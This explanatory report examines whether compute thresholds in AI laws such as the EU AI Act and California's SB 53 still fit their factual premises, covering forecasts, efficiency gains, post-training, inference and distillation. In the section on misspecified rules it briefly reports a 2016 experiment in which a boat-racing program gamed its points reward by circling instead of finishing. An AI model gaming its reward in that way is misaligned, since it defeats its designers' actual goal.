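# Revising Statutory Thresholds When Their Factual Premise Changes

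## What does it mean for a legal threshold to rest on a factual premise?

A legal threshold is a number in a law above or below which a duty, power or exemption applies. Examples include speed limits, tax brackets and the deal sizes at which merging companies must notify an antitrust authority. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, sets a threshold for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. Under Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the law presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. The model then counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft.

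Negotiators settled on the 10^25 threshold in 2023, when very few models were near it. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a set of questions and answers from that December, defended the threshold by saying that it captured the most advanced models of the day, OpenAI's GPT-4 and "likely" Google DeepMind's Gemini. A year later, the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that "a handful of companies" developed such models and that this might change.

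A number chosen in this way rests on a factual premise, which is the state of affairs or trend that lawmakers assumed when they chose it. Here they assumed that 10^25 operations marked the leading edge of the field and that few companies would reach that level. A premise can hold for decades or fail within months, but the number stays in force until someone with the authority to change it does so.

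### What the number counts

Training an AI model means running large amounts of data through it while a computer adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical values that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. A FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The figure 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

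Total compute is easy to confuse with computing speed, which engineers measure in operations per second. The two are related by a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of running time

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of one Nvidia A100, an AI processor that performs 312 trillion operations a second. In a week it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. A developer would need some 53,000 of these chips running without pause for a week to reach the EU's threshold, or 5,300 for ten weeks. Some rules also use speed. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since rescinded, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations in total. It also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

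Sources disagree about which operations belong in the total. Recital 111 of the Act counts everything meant to improve the model before release, including the main training run (pre-training), the generation of artificial training data, and fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts the model afterwards. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, that downstream companies repeat it many times, and that the known statistical relation is between performance and pre-training compute. Their first point is itself a factual premise, and it is now dated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, a further stage of training, and the computing power a model uses when it runs have both grown in relative importance.

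### Why lawmakers write numbers

A legislature worried about dangerous AI models could order developers to take reasonable care with them. Legal theorists call this kind of command a standard and distinguish it from a rule, whose content is already filled in. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), an economic analysis, Louis Kaplow explains the difference as one of timing, since lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or agency decides what a standard requires afterwards. Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) illustrates this with water pollution. A rule lists the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard forbids releasing hazardous substances and leaves an adjudicator to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous.

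The timing determines who does the work. Under a rule, the lawmaker draws up the list once, and everybody can then consult it easily. Under a standard, the lawmaker skips that work, and every affected party and adjudicator has to repeat it. Rules are therefore worth the effort where the same kind of conduct comes up often. They also guide conduct better, since people are more likely to follow law that they can look up.

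A rule has the disadvantage that its content is fixed at enactment. An adjudicator who applies a standard in 2026 can use what people know in 2026, whereas a number set in 2023 reflects what lawmakers knew, or guessed, in 2023. This problem is separate from crudeness, since Kaplow points out that rules can be very detailed, as tax codes are, and that standards are often applied roughly in practice. Lawmakers who find one number too blunt can set several. Executive Order 14110, for example, included a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

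Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is a practical basis for an AI threshold. A developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas a model's capabilities can be tested only once the model exists. A cloud provider could confirm the figure without seeing trade secrets. And because compute costs money, a high threshold would not affect small developers. They want the threshold to serve only as an initial filter for which models regulators examine, with closer evaluation determining what precautions follow. As for verification in practice, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that none of the three jurisdictions it compares has an independent technical means of checking the figures that developers report.

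The threshold mostly saves effort for developers below it, who can see, without hiring anyone to evaluate their models, that the heavier duties do not apply. Kaplow's point about frequency therefore need not count against the rule, even though it caught perhaps two models when it was written and regulators could have examined those one by one. The Act also allows exceptions in both directions. The presumption is rebuttable, so a developer above the threshold may argue that its model lacks the capabilities in question, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

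### Purpose, proxy and number

Recital 111 explains that the threshold is meant to control systemic risks, which lawmakers traced to "particularly high capabilities". Because capabilities are hard to assess in advance, they used training compute as a proxy, calling it "one of the relevant approximations". They set the value at 10^25, which the recital describes as "an initial threshold" for later adjustment. Each step in this reasoning can fail while the others remain sound.

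The number in a compute threshold can become outdated even if more compute still means more capability. If every serious developer starts training on ten times as much compute, the threshold no longer picks out the leaders, though a higher one would. The Act is vulnerable to this because the recital defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, a standard that changes as the field advances, while the threshold is a fixed count of operations.

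The proxy fails when compute stops tracking capability. In 2025 a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told the law firm Pinsent Masons that large numbers of models had probably passed the threshold, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities were possible with less compute. Raising the threshold would leave fewer models above it, but more models like DeepSeek's would fall below it. Lowering it would have the opposite effects.

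The link between capability and risk is the least visible of the three. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area and still score poorly on general tests of ability. Risk also depends on conditions outside the model. The Commission's 2024 document anticipates "potential societal adaptation", so a capability that alarms regulators now may worry them less once defenses improve. The threshold would then be out of date even if compute tracked capability perfectly.

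*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". It advises policymakers to provide for updating the values of the existing metric and, where needed, for replacing the metric.

### When a rule is misspecified

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes what happens when a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. The term "misspecification" comes from AI safety research, and the article illustrates the problem with a 2016 OpenAI experiment. Researchers wanted a program to win a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming it would earn them by finishing quickly. The program instead learned to drive in tight circles, collecting the same bonuses repeatedly while crashing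 into other boats.

Such a rule can cover too much or too little. The article uses the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's hypothetical ban on vehicles in a park as an example. If the ban's sole purpose is to protect visitors from diesel fumes, it is over-inclusive, because it also excludes vehicles that emit none. If its purpose is to prevent loud music, it is under-inclusive, because it doesn't cover portable speakers. Some mismatch between a rule and its purpose is normal and even desirable. "Speed Limit 55" forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but it is far easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely".

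The failure of a threshold's factual premise is weaker evidence that the threshold is misspecified than it seems. Misspecification is a judgment about how well the rule still serves its purpose, taking into account the benefits of simplicity, and a change in the facts doesn't settle that judgment. For example, a speed limit that lawmakers set to save fuel may still save lives after fuel becomes cheap.

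Some misspecified rules do not have a failed premise behind them. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars contained a drafting mistake from the start. It defined an autonomous vehicle so loosely that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace it. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, by contrast, rested on a premise that later failed. Congress expected digital audio tape to become the household standard and built the statute around it, leaving recordings on computer hard drives outside the key definition. Tape never caught on, and the law was obsolete within six years of enactment. A federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover an early MP3 player, which copied its music from a hard drive.

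### Four kinds of premise

Numbers in statutes depend on at least four kinds of factual premise. One is the value of money. A merger law that requires notice of every deal above a fixed sum will cover deals that are smaller and smaller in real terms as prices rise. Another is the pace of a technology. In 1991 US export controls treated any computer above 195 million theoretical operations per second as a supercomputer, and by the end of 2000 the government had raised that limit to 85,000 million.

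A threshold can also rest on a less obvious premise about the limits of measurement. The Delaney Clause, added to US food law in 1958, bars any amount of a food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, so its strictness in practice depends on how small a trace laboratories can detect. *Regulation Of Cancer-Causing Food Additives* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, drew on 50 interviews with researchers, former officials, and industry and consumer representatives. Most of the experts wanted the clause changed, partly because chemists could by then detect substances at parts per billion or trillion, including carcinogens at levels that might pose no significant risk. Defenders replied that zero was the prudent choice because nobody could quantify the risk from a carcinogen. The government had taken the same position in 1960, when the responsible cabinet secretary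 told Congress that no one knew how to establish a safe dose. The clause thus rested on two premises, the limits of detection and the inability to establish a safe dose, and better detection undermined only the first.

Congress dealt with measurement more directly in 1962, when it allowed carcinogenic drugs in animal feed if methods approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found "no residue" in the meat. The Justice Department concluded in *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995) that the FDA did not have to adopt a more sensitive method each time one appeared. But if a method did reveal a residue of concern, the agency could not call it "no residue" on the ground that the risk was insignificant.

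The remaining premise is about how many parties the threshold will cover. Lawmakers who expect a duty to fall on a handful of large companies may make it demanding, but the same duty may be too demanding for dozens of firms with fewer resources. The EU's compute threshold rests on this premise, as well as on premises about how fast technology advances and how well measurement works. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies three assumptions behind the threshold and judges all of them problematic: that regulators can obtain reliable compute figures, that the threshold separates riskier models from safer ones, and that it will remain useful as the field advances.

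### Where the number sits

What anyone can do about a failed premise depends first on the legal form of the number.

| Where the number sits | Example | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| In a statute | 10^25 FLOP in Article 51 of the AI Act | The legislature, or a body to which the statute gives the power |
| In an agency's rules under a statute | The residue concentrations that the FDA set for animal drugs | The agency, by its rulemaking procedure and within the limits of the statute |
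| In non-binding guidance | 10^23 FLOP in the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models | The body that issued the guidance |

Changing a number in a statute normally requires a new statute, but Article 51 of the EU's AI Act directs the Commission to amend the Act's threshold by delegated act, a measure that alters non-essential parts of an EU law under powers that the law itself grants. Agencies can move faster than legislatures, though US agencies must ordinarily publish a proposal, take comments and then wait 30 days before a rule takes effect. They can sometimes shorten this process. In October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the waiting period and brought new export limits on AI chips into force less than a week after announcing them.

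Thresholds set in guidance are the easiest to revise and the least secure to rely on. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, images or video from text normally counts as general-purpose, and so comes under the Act's basic duties. The FAQ allows exceptions above and below the threshold and states that the guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission nonetheless bases its enforcement on them. Kaplow's test depends on how much of a law's content people know in advance, whatever its wording. By that test, developers have good reason to treat 10^23 FLOP as a rule, even though the Commission can replace it without amending the Act.

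## What did the compute thresholds in AI laws assume, and what has changed?

The two best-known compute thresholds, 10^26 operations in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and 10^25 in the EU's AI Act, date from October and December 2023. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The EU threshold was therefore just below the strongest models of the day, and the US threshold was above all of them.

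More than a year passed before any known model reached the American threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies the first as Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. President Trump had revoked the order a few weeks earlier, on the first day of his second term, so no publicly known model had passed the threshold while the order was in force. xAI may still have had to report Grok-3 before its release, because the order also covered training that a company was planning or had under way.

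The drafters of the order meant 10^26 as a stopgap. The Secretary of Commerce was supposed to replace it with the department's own definition (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*), but this never happened. The order is no longer in force, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the same figure to define a frontier model. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* lists Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, among those who recommended the figure.

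### The reasoning behind the numbers

Caputo, a researcher at Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, reconstructs the beliefs lawmakers relied on. AI researchers had found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall predictably as its developer adds computing power and data. These scaling laws let companies forecast roughly how good a model would be before paying for it. If scale was the main source of new capabilities, regulators could forecast in the same way. They could also expect to deal with only a few large companies, since few could afford enough chips and electricity, and they could find those companies by tracking the chips.

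Lawmakers also assumed that developers use nearly all of the computing power for a model in one very large pretraining run and make only minor adjustments afterward. If so, a single compute figure, known at one point in time, can determine the model's legal status.

The thresholds therefore depended on four assumptions: that compute tracks capability, that few models would cross them, that a developer whose model did cross would be rich, and that most of the compute would go into a single training run. Some of these assumptions have held up better than others.

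### How many models have crossed

The assumption about the number of models was the first to fail. The European Commission expected the threshold to pick out one or two leading models, but Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 operations and another 22 that it cannot rule out. Its list stops in mid-2025, so the current total must be higher. The number of companies has grown much less. The 33 models come from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic built 19 of them. The Commission's 2024 remark that "a handful of companies" made such models is therefore closer to the current situation than its expectation about the number of models.

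Kumar and Manning forecast how many AI models will exceed the compute thresholds. Using Epoch AI's data on notable models released from 2017 to 2023, they modeled how training compute would be distributed across future releases under several scenarios, then counted the models above each threshold. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 floating-point operations and 81 above 10^26.

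Epoch AI's own projection starts by estimating the size of the largest training run in each future year from the money invested in the computing cluster, the performance each dollar buys, and the length of the run. It then assigns every other model a fraction of that maximum, following a pattern that has been fairly stable since 2010, with a few models near the top and many far below. Finally, it applies this distribution to the expected number of notable models and counts those above the threshold. In the median case, the largest run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year, which by 2030 requires a cluster costing $200 billion. In the conservative case, investment levels off at $30 billion and only about three models a year come near the frontier.

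| Date | Threshold | Models above it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 (a count) | 10^25 | 33, and possibly 22 more | Epoch AI |
| Start of 2027 | 10^26 | About 30 (scenarios: 10 to 80) | Epoch AI |
| End of 2028 | 10^25 | 165 | Kumar and Manning |
| End of 2028 | 10^26 | 81 | Kumar and Manning |
| Start of 2030 | 10^26 | 235 (scenarios: 61 to 528) | Epoch AI |

Interpolating smoothly between Epoch AI's two median figures for 10^26 gives roughly 120 models at the start of 2029, about 50% more than Kumar and Manning expect. That difference is small compared with the spread between scenarios, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks because both forecasts draw on the same dataset. The conservative case is more telling, because even if AI disappoints investors, about 60 models will have passed a threshold that none had passed when Biden signed the order. Epoch AI concludes that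 regulators will have to cope with large numbers of models or raise the threshold over time.

Both forecasts probably undercount. Epoch AI includes only notable models, such as those that are widely cited or used, and the undercount grows further from the frontier. In May 2025 its researchers knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 operations, the figure in the Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models, but classed only 156 as notable. They also count a base model and the versions its developer derives from it as one model, so a regulator who counted versions separately would have a longer list.

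### Does crossing still mean a rich developer?

In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a training run would cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. They assumed a rent of $1.80 an hour for one Nvidia H100 processor, which they called optimistic, and excluded the cost of staff and of experiments before the final run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, shows that chip performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled. If the rental cost per operation halved as a result, the two runs would now cost roughly $3.5 million and $35 million.

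A well-funded start-up can pay the smaller sum. Frontier companies now spend far more, as their training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, fifty times the EU's threshold. The assumption still holds reasonably well at 10^26 but no longer at 10^25.

Some American legislators have stopped relying on compute to identify wealthy developers. California reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would drop compute altogether and cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

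### Does compute still track capability?

Among models of the same generation, training compute still tracks capability. The best evidence comes from Epoch AI's method for estimating training compute, which many companies no longer publish. Its researchers infer the figure from a model's scores on standard tests. When they tried this on models whose compute they knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The errors would be much larger if compute and capability were no longer closely related. However, the researchers use only reasonably efficient recent models for the comparison, because the relation shifts from year to year, and they do not apply the method to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

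The yearly shift comes from algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. Developers find better algorithms and better data, and the same result then takes fewer operations. Researchers express this by adjusting the raw count:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

If training methods become twice as efficient, a run of 10^25 operations can produce a model that would previously have required 2 × 10^25. Models below a fixed threshold in raw operations can therefore become more capable each year.

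Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls vary widely. A much-cited 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues found that pretraining compute for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, covers 2023 to 2025 and includes training after the main run. It fits a trend line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and estimates a fall of 16 to 60 times a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Ho reviews the literature and settles on about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2 and 50. He calls the evidence shoddy. Few companies disclose their compute, developers can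 train models specifically for the tests, and one critic has argued that the growth rate in Ho's own earlier work could be up to nine times too high.

Even so, at the slow end of Ho's range, a developer could have matched GPT-4 with less compute than the EU's threshold before the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. GPT-4 was released in March 2023 and trained with roughly twice the threshold of 10^25 operations. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, a developer could have matched it with less than the threshold about four months later. If efficiency only doubled each year, that would have taken about thirteen months, until spring 2024. Reason Foundation, which warned that California's fixed number would drift away from the capability it was meant to capture, assumed that efficiency doubles every 16 months, while Ho's central estimate implies a doubling in under four months.

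An important counterargument comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined the claim that pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main innovations one at a time and measured the effect. In small training runs, these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and the researchers estimate that others from the literature add less than another tenfold. Much of the rest comes from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the run. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

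If this is right, a developer who stays below a threshold also misses part of the efficiency gain, and compute remains a better proxy than the headline rates suggest. But the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23, a hundredth of the EU's threshold. Ho also thinks better training data explains much of the recent progress, and small developers can benefit from that too.

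### Training after the main run

The remaining assumption, that nearly all the compute goes into one run, was sound in 2023. Adjusting a model after pretraining usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and Heim and Koessler knew of no large model for which it took more than about 14%. They also cited estimates that such enhancements could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, so capability could already rise a good deal while the official count barely moved.

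Reinforcement learning has since made this stage far more important. After pretraining, the developer gives the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming tasks. The model produces many attempts, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful approaches more likely. The developer then repeats the cycle. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, marking only the final answer is enough for models to develop sophisticated reasoning, including checking and correcting their work, which nobody trained them to do directly.

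A model's capability no longer tracks the size of its pretraining run. One entry in *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's research index, explains that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less total compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Another finds that reasoning models brought as large an improvement as the Transformer had, at least on some tests. The best score on Epoch AI's index of overall capability has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

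Recital 111 of the AI Act differs from Heim and Koessler on whether post-training compute counts toward the total. The choice made little difference when post-training used 1% of the compute, but it could now determine whether a model is covered. Outsiders cannot tell how often it does, because companies publish too little about post-training for Ho to establish even a trend.

Caputo went further in 2025 and warned that pretraining might be near its limit because companies were running short of text to train on. Total spending on compute does not suggest a general retreat from scale, and Epoch AI still estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. But a company can now choose between a bigger pretraining run and more work on a smaller model.

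### Computation at the time of use

Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, also takes computation. A reasoning model generates a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. A user can let the chain run longer, or have the model attempt the same problem many times and keep the best result. Both methods improve answers to hard problems without changing the model's parameters or its training compute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes inference compute as roughly interchangeable with training compute for difficult reasoning.

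In an illustrative example from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a capability that takes 10^26 training operations when the model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 when the model makes up for less training with repeated attempts or longer reasoning. The model with less training would fall below both the American and the European thresholds. Ansari reviewed the EU Act, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging code of practice and found that none of them attaches any duty to inference.

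Cost used to limit this substitution, since somebody must pay for the extra computation each time, but that cost has fallen sharply. In September 2026 Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI published *The Plunging Price of Thought*, which tracks five tests of mathematics, science and game skills. They found the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date, counting both the amount of text the model generated and the price per unit of text. The cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article on the Portuguese technology site Pplware, gives their example of a test of doctoral-level science questions. OpenAI's o3 scored 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

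Prices fall fastest for the newest capabilities, the ones frontier regulation is about. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the cost of a given score drops by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it and by 32% a quarter two years later. These figures are based on prices, which include profit margins, and assume a user who always switches to the cheapest model. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a separate study, finds a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. Both rates show that extra inference is becoming a cheap way to make up for a small training run, but they don't measure the cost of training, so they don't directly show that a threshold is out of date. For someone who needs a dangerous answer only once, even an expensive inference run might be worth paying for.

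### Training a small model on a larger one's outputs

A developer can also build a capable model by training it on the output of an existing one. In distillation, a large model, the teacher, solves many problems and writes out its reasoning, and the developer trains a much smaller model to reproduce those worked solutions. This takes far less compute than finding the solutions by trial and error. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) notes that for models of up to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, reinforcement learning typically gives worse results than distillation and takes much more compute.

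Recital 111 counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, so a student model's total includes the computation used to produce the teacher's answers. The recital does not mention the far larger amount used to train the teacher. The student may therefore stay well under the threshold while having much of the capability that led lawmakers to regulate its teacher.

Distillation requires a strong teacher model, which someone must train first. Compute therefore still strongly affects who reaches a new capability first, but it is a much weaker predictor of who has it a year later. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best openly available models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures.

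### The defense of compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler anticipated many of these difficulties in 2024, including rising efficiency and falling prices, and defended compute thresholds anyway. They expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, giving regulators time to update the thresholds and add other measures. Their main argument is that developers know how much compute a model will use before they train it, while the alternatives come too late or are too hard to measure. For example, regulators can count users only after a model's release, and nobody has a simple way to calculate effective compute. Knowing early matters most for security, because a company has to protect a dangerous model from theft during training, before anyone can test it.

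Heim and Koessler also argue that compute thresholds are hard to avoid. With a given method, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model, whereas one who deliberately lowers a test score might give up little capability. This argument holds for developers who simply cut compute, but it is less convincing against the techniques that Ansari takes from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, such as fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models and relying heavily on inference. Heim and Koessler regard efficiency gains as ordinary progress rather than evasion, but the duties don't apply to a capable model below the threshold, whatever its developer's motive.

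Only developers know precisely how much training compute they used, though cloud providers could verify the figures if regulators arranged for it. Six of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list have estimates within 20% of the EU's threshold, which is too close for outsiders to tell whether those models exceed it.

The strongest part of the defense is that the threshold is only an initial filter, followed by closer evaluation. Other regulators use thresholds this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts its ecological risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then studies the site thoroughly. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they create. Heim and Koessler add that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties.

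Existing laws follow this advice only in part. In the EU a developer can contest the presumption, but Caputo expects the 10^25 figure to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives a regulator with few staff a clear cutoff for where to stop looking. In California 10^26 is part of the definition of a frontier model. The duties there are mostly to publish and report, which suits a crude measure, but the definition excludes any model below that number, however capable.

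Some of the failed assumptions do less harm than others when the threshold is only a first filter. If too many models cross it, regulators can examine them briefly and release the harmless ones, so the growing count is mainly a problem of cost and staff. If a capable model stays below it because its developer used distillation or relies on inference compute, nobody examines the model at the second stage, however good the tests are. The Commission can designate such a model under the AI Act, but it must first learn that the model deserves attention, which the threshold was supposed to show. Ansari therefore keeps compute thresholds as a preliminary screen and calls them necessary but not sufficient.

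## Should an outdated compute threshold go up or down?

Trends in AI give reasons to move an outdated compute threshold in either direction. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* notes that the growing number of models above 10^25 operations is a reason to raise the threshold, but DeepSeek's success with less compute is a reason to lower it. Raising it would also fit the Commission's campaign to cut red tape, while lowering it would recognize that other developers will also learn to do more with less compute. The choice depends on what the threshold is for.

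### The same threshold three years on

The EU's number dates from December 2023, so it is now three years old. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as the much-cited estimate for 2012 to 2023 has it, and that the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, which is still Epoch AI's estimate. A capability that took 10^25 operations in 2023 now takes:

10^25 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23

A threshold that keeps the same distance from the largest training runs, on the other hand, has to rise to:

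10^25 × 5^3 = 1.25 × 10^27

These answers differ by a factor of 3,375, and the gap grows fifteenfold with every further year.

Threefold is now a low estimate of the efficiency gain. Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI newsletter was tenfold a year, which lowers the capability-based threshold to 10^22 and widens the gap to a factor of 125,000. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a gain of two- to sixfold a year. Even at twofold, the two answers would differ by a factor of 1,000, so measuring the trend better would not settle whether the threshold should go up or down.

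| What the threshold should hold constant | Assumed change per year | Where 10^25 ends up after three years |
|---|---|---|
| The capability of the models it catches | Efficiency × 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| The capability of the models it catches | Efficiency × 10 | 10^22 |
| Its distance from the largest training runs | Largest runs × 5 | 1.25 × 10^27 |
| The cost of a training run that reaches it | Chip performance per dollar × 1.49 | 3.3 × 10^25 |

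### Watching the newest models

Heim and Koessler believe that the AI Act's threshold should move with the frontier. They argue that if the drafters had wanted regulators to compare models with the most advanced ones of a particular date, they would have named the date for legal certainty. The Act also requires the Commission to amend the threshold to reflect "the state of the art".

One reason to watch the newest models is that abilities can appear suddenly as training runs grow. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress, but according to the article, only the right answer matters for many tasks. If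 surprises are most likely in the largest models, regulators with few staff should look there first.

In July 2025, experts who had helped draft the risk chapters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models called for a higher threshold, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). In their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they argue from the Act's definition that if systemic risk concerns the most advanced models, a threshold that hundreds of models will cross within a few years no longer identifies it.

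The table makes the size of the increase look more certain than it is. A threshold of 1.25 × 10^27 would be above every publicly known model, since the largest known training run, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10^26. Growth may have slowed, or companies may not have disclosed their largest runs. Comparing the threshold with known models gives a much lower figure of about 10^26. That is about a fifth of Grok 4's compute, just as the 2023 threshold was about a fifth of Gemini 1.0 Ultra's. A regulator who wants the threshold to follow the frontier should therefore base it on actual models rather than an extrapolated growth rate.

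Raising the threshold also exempts older models whose capabilities have not changed. At 10^26, for example, Gemini 1.0 Ultra would no longer be covered. This is reasonable if regulators have since learned that models of its class pose little danger, but the passage of time alone does not show that. Heim and Koessler expect regulators to learn this over time, so they think a threshold set out of caution will probably rise.

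### Keeping the number of regulated firms manageable

A threshold can also limit how much work regulators and companies have to do. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the experts who chaired the drafting of the code suggested raising the threshold to 10^26, which would substantially cut the number of models the EU's AI Office has to handle. That reduction might not last. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 81 models above 10^26 at the end of 2028, about half the number above 10^25 but far more than the one or two the Commission had in mind in 2023.

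Others want a higher threshold to protect smaller companies. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany have pushed for one to ease the burden on local firms. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26, ideally before the duties took effect in August 2025. It argued that 10^25 covered less capable models than lawmakers had intended.

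The submission also objected to adding the compute used to modify a model to the compute used to train the original. If the original was just below 10^25, a small firm that made minor changes could become responsible for a systemic-risk model, and might avoid making safety improvements to stay below the threshold. This is a fair objection to the counting rule, but raising the threshold to 10^26 would not answer it, because a firm that modified a model just below the new threshold would have the same problem.

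If the aim is to regulate only companies that can afford to comply, the threshold should follow the cost of training. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown by an average of 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the same money buys about 3.3 times as much compute after three years, which would justify raising a threshold of 10^25 to about 3.3 × 10^25. Raising it to 10^26 on this ground would also require arguing that the original threshold was already too low because it caught firms that could not afford to comply.

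Heim and Koessler warn that regulators who raise a threshold to reduce burdens on companies accept more risk. Cheaper chips let more companies train a model with 10^25 operations, but they don't make the model less capable. Algorithmic progress worsens this trade-off because it also lets smaller companies train capable models. If regulators lower the threshold to cover these models, they burden the smaller companies they may have wanted to spare.

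### Catching a fixed level of danger

A threshold meant to catch every model above some level of danger has to fall as methods improve. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, recommended that a 10^25 threshold be "adjusted downwards periodically" as algorithms and hardware get better. Better algorithms are a sound reason to lower it. Better hardware is a weaker reason, because it makes training cheaper and faster but doesn't change the capability that a given number of operations yields.

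The strongest case for lowering the threshold comes from people who want governments to be able to stop AI development. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an international agreement under which states would ban training runs above a compute limit and move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers. Barnett argues that governments would have to lower the limit if developers became able to train a catastrophically dangerous model below it.

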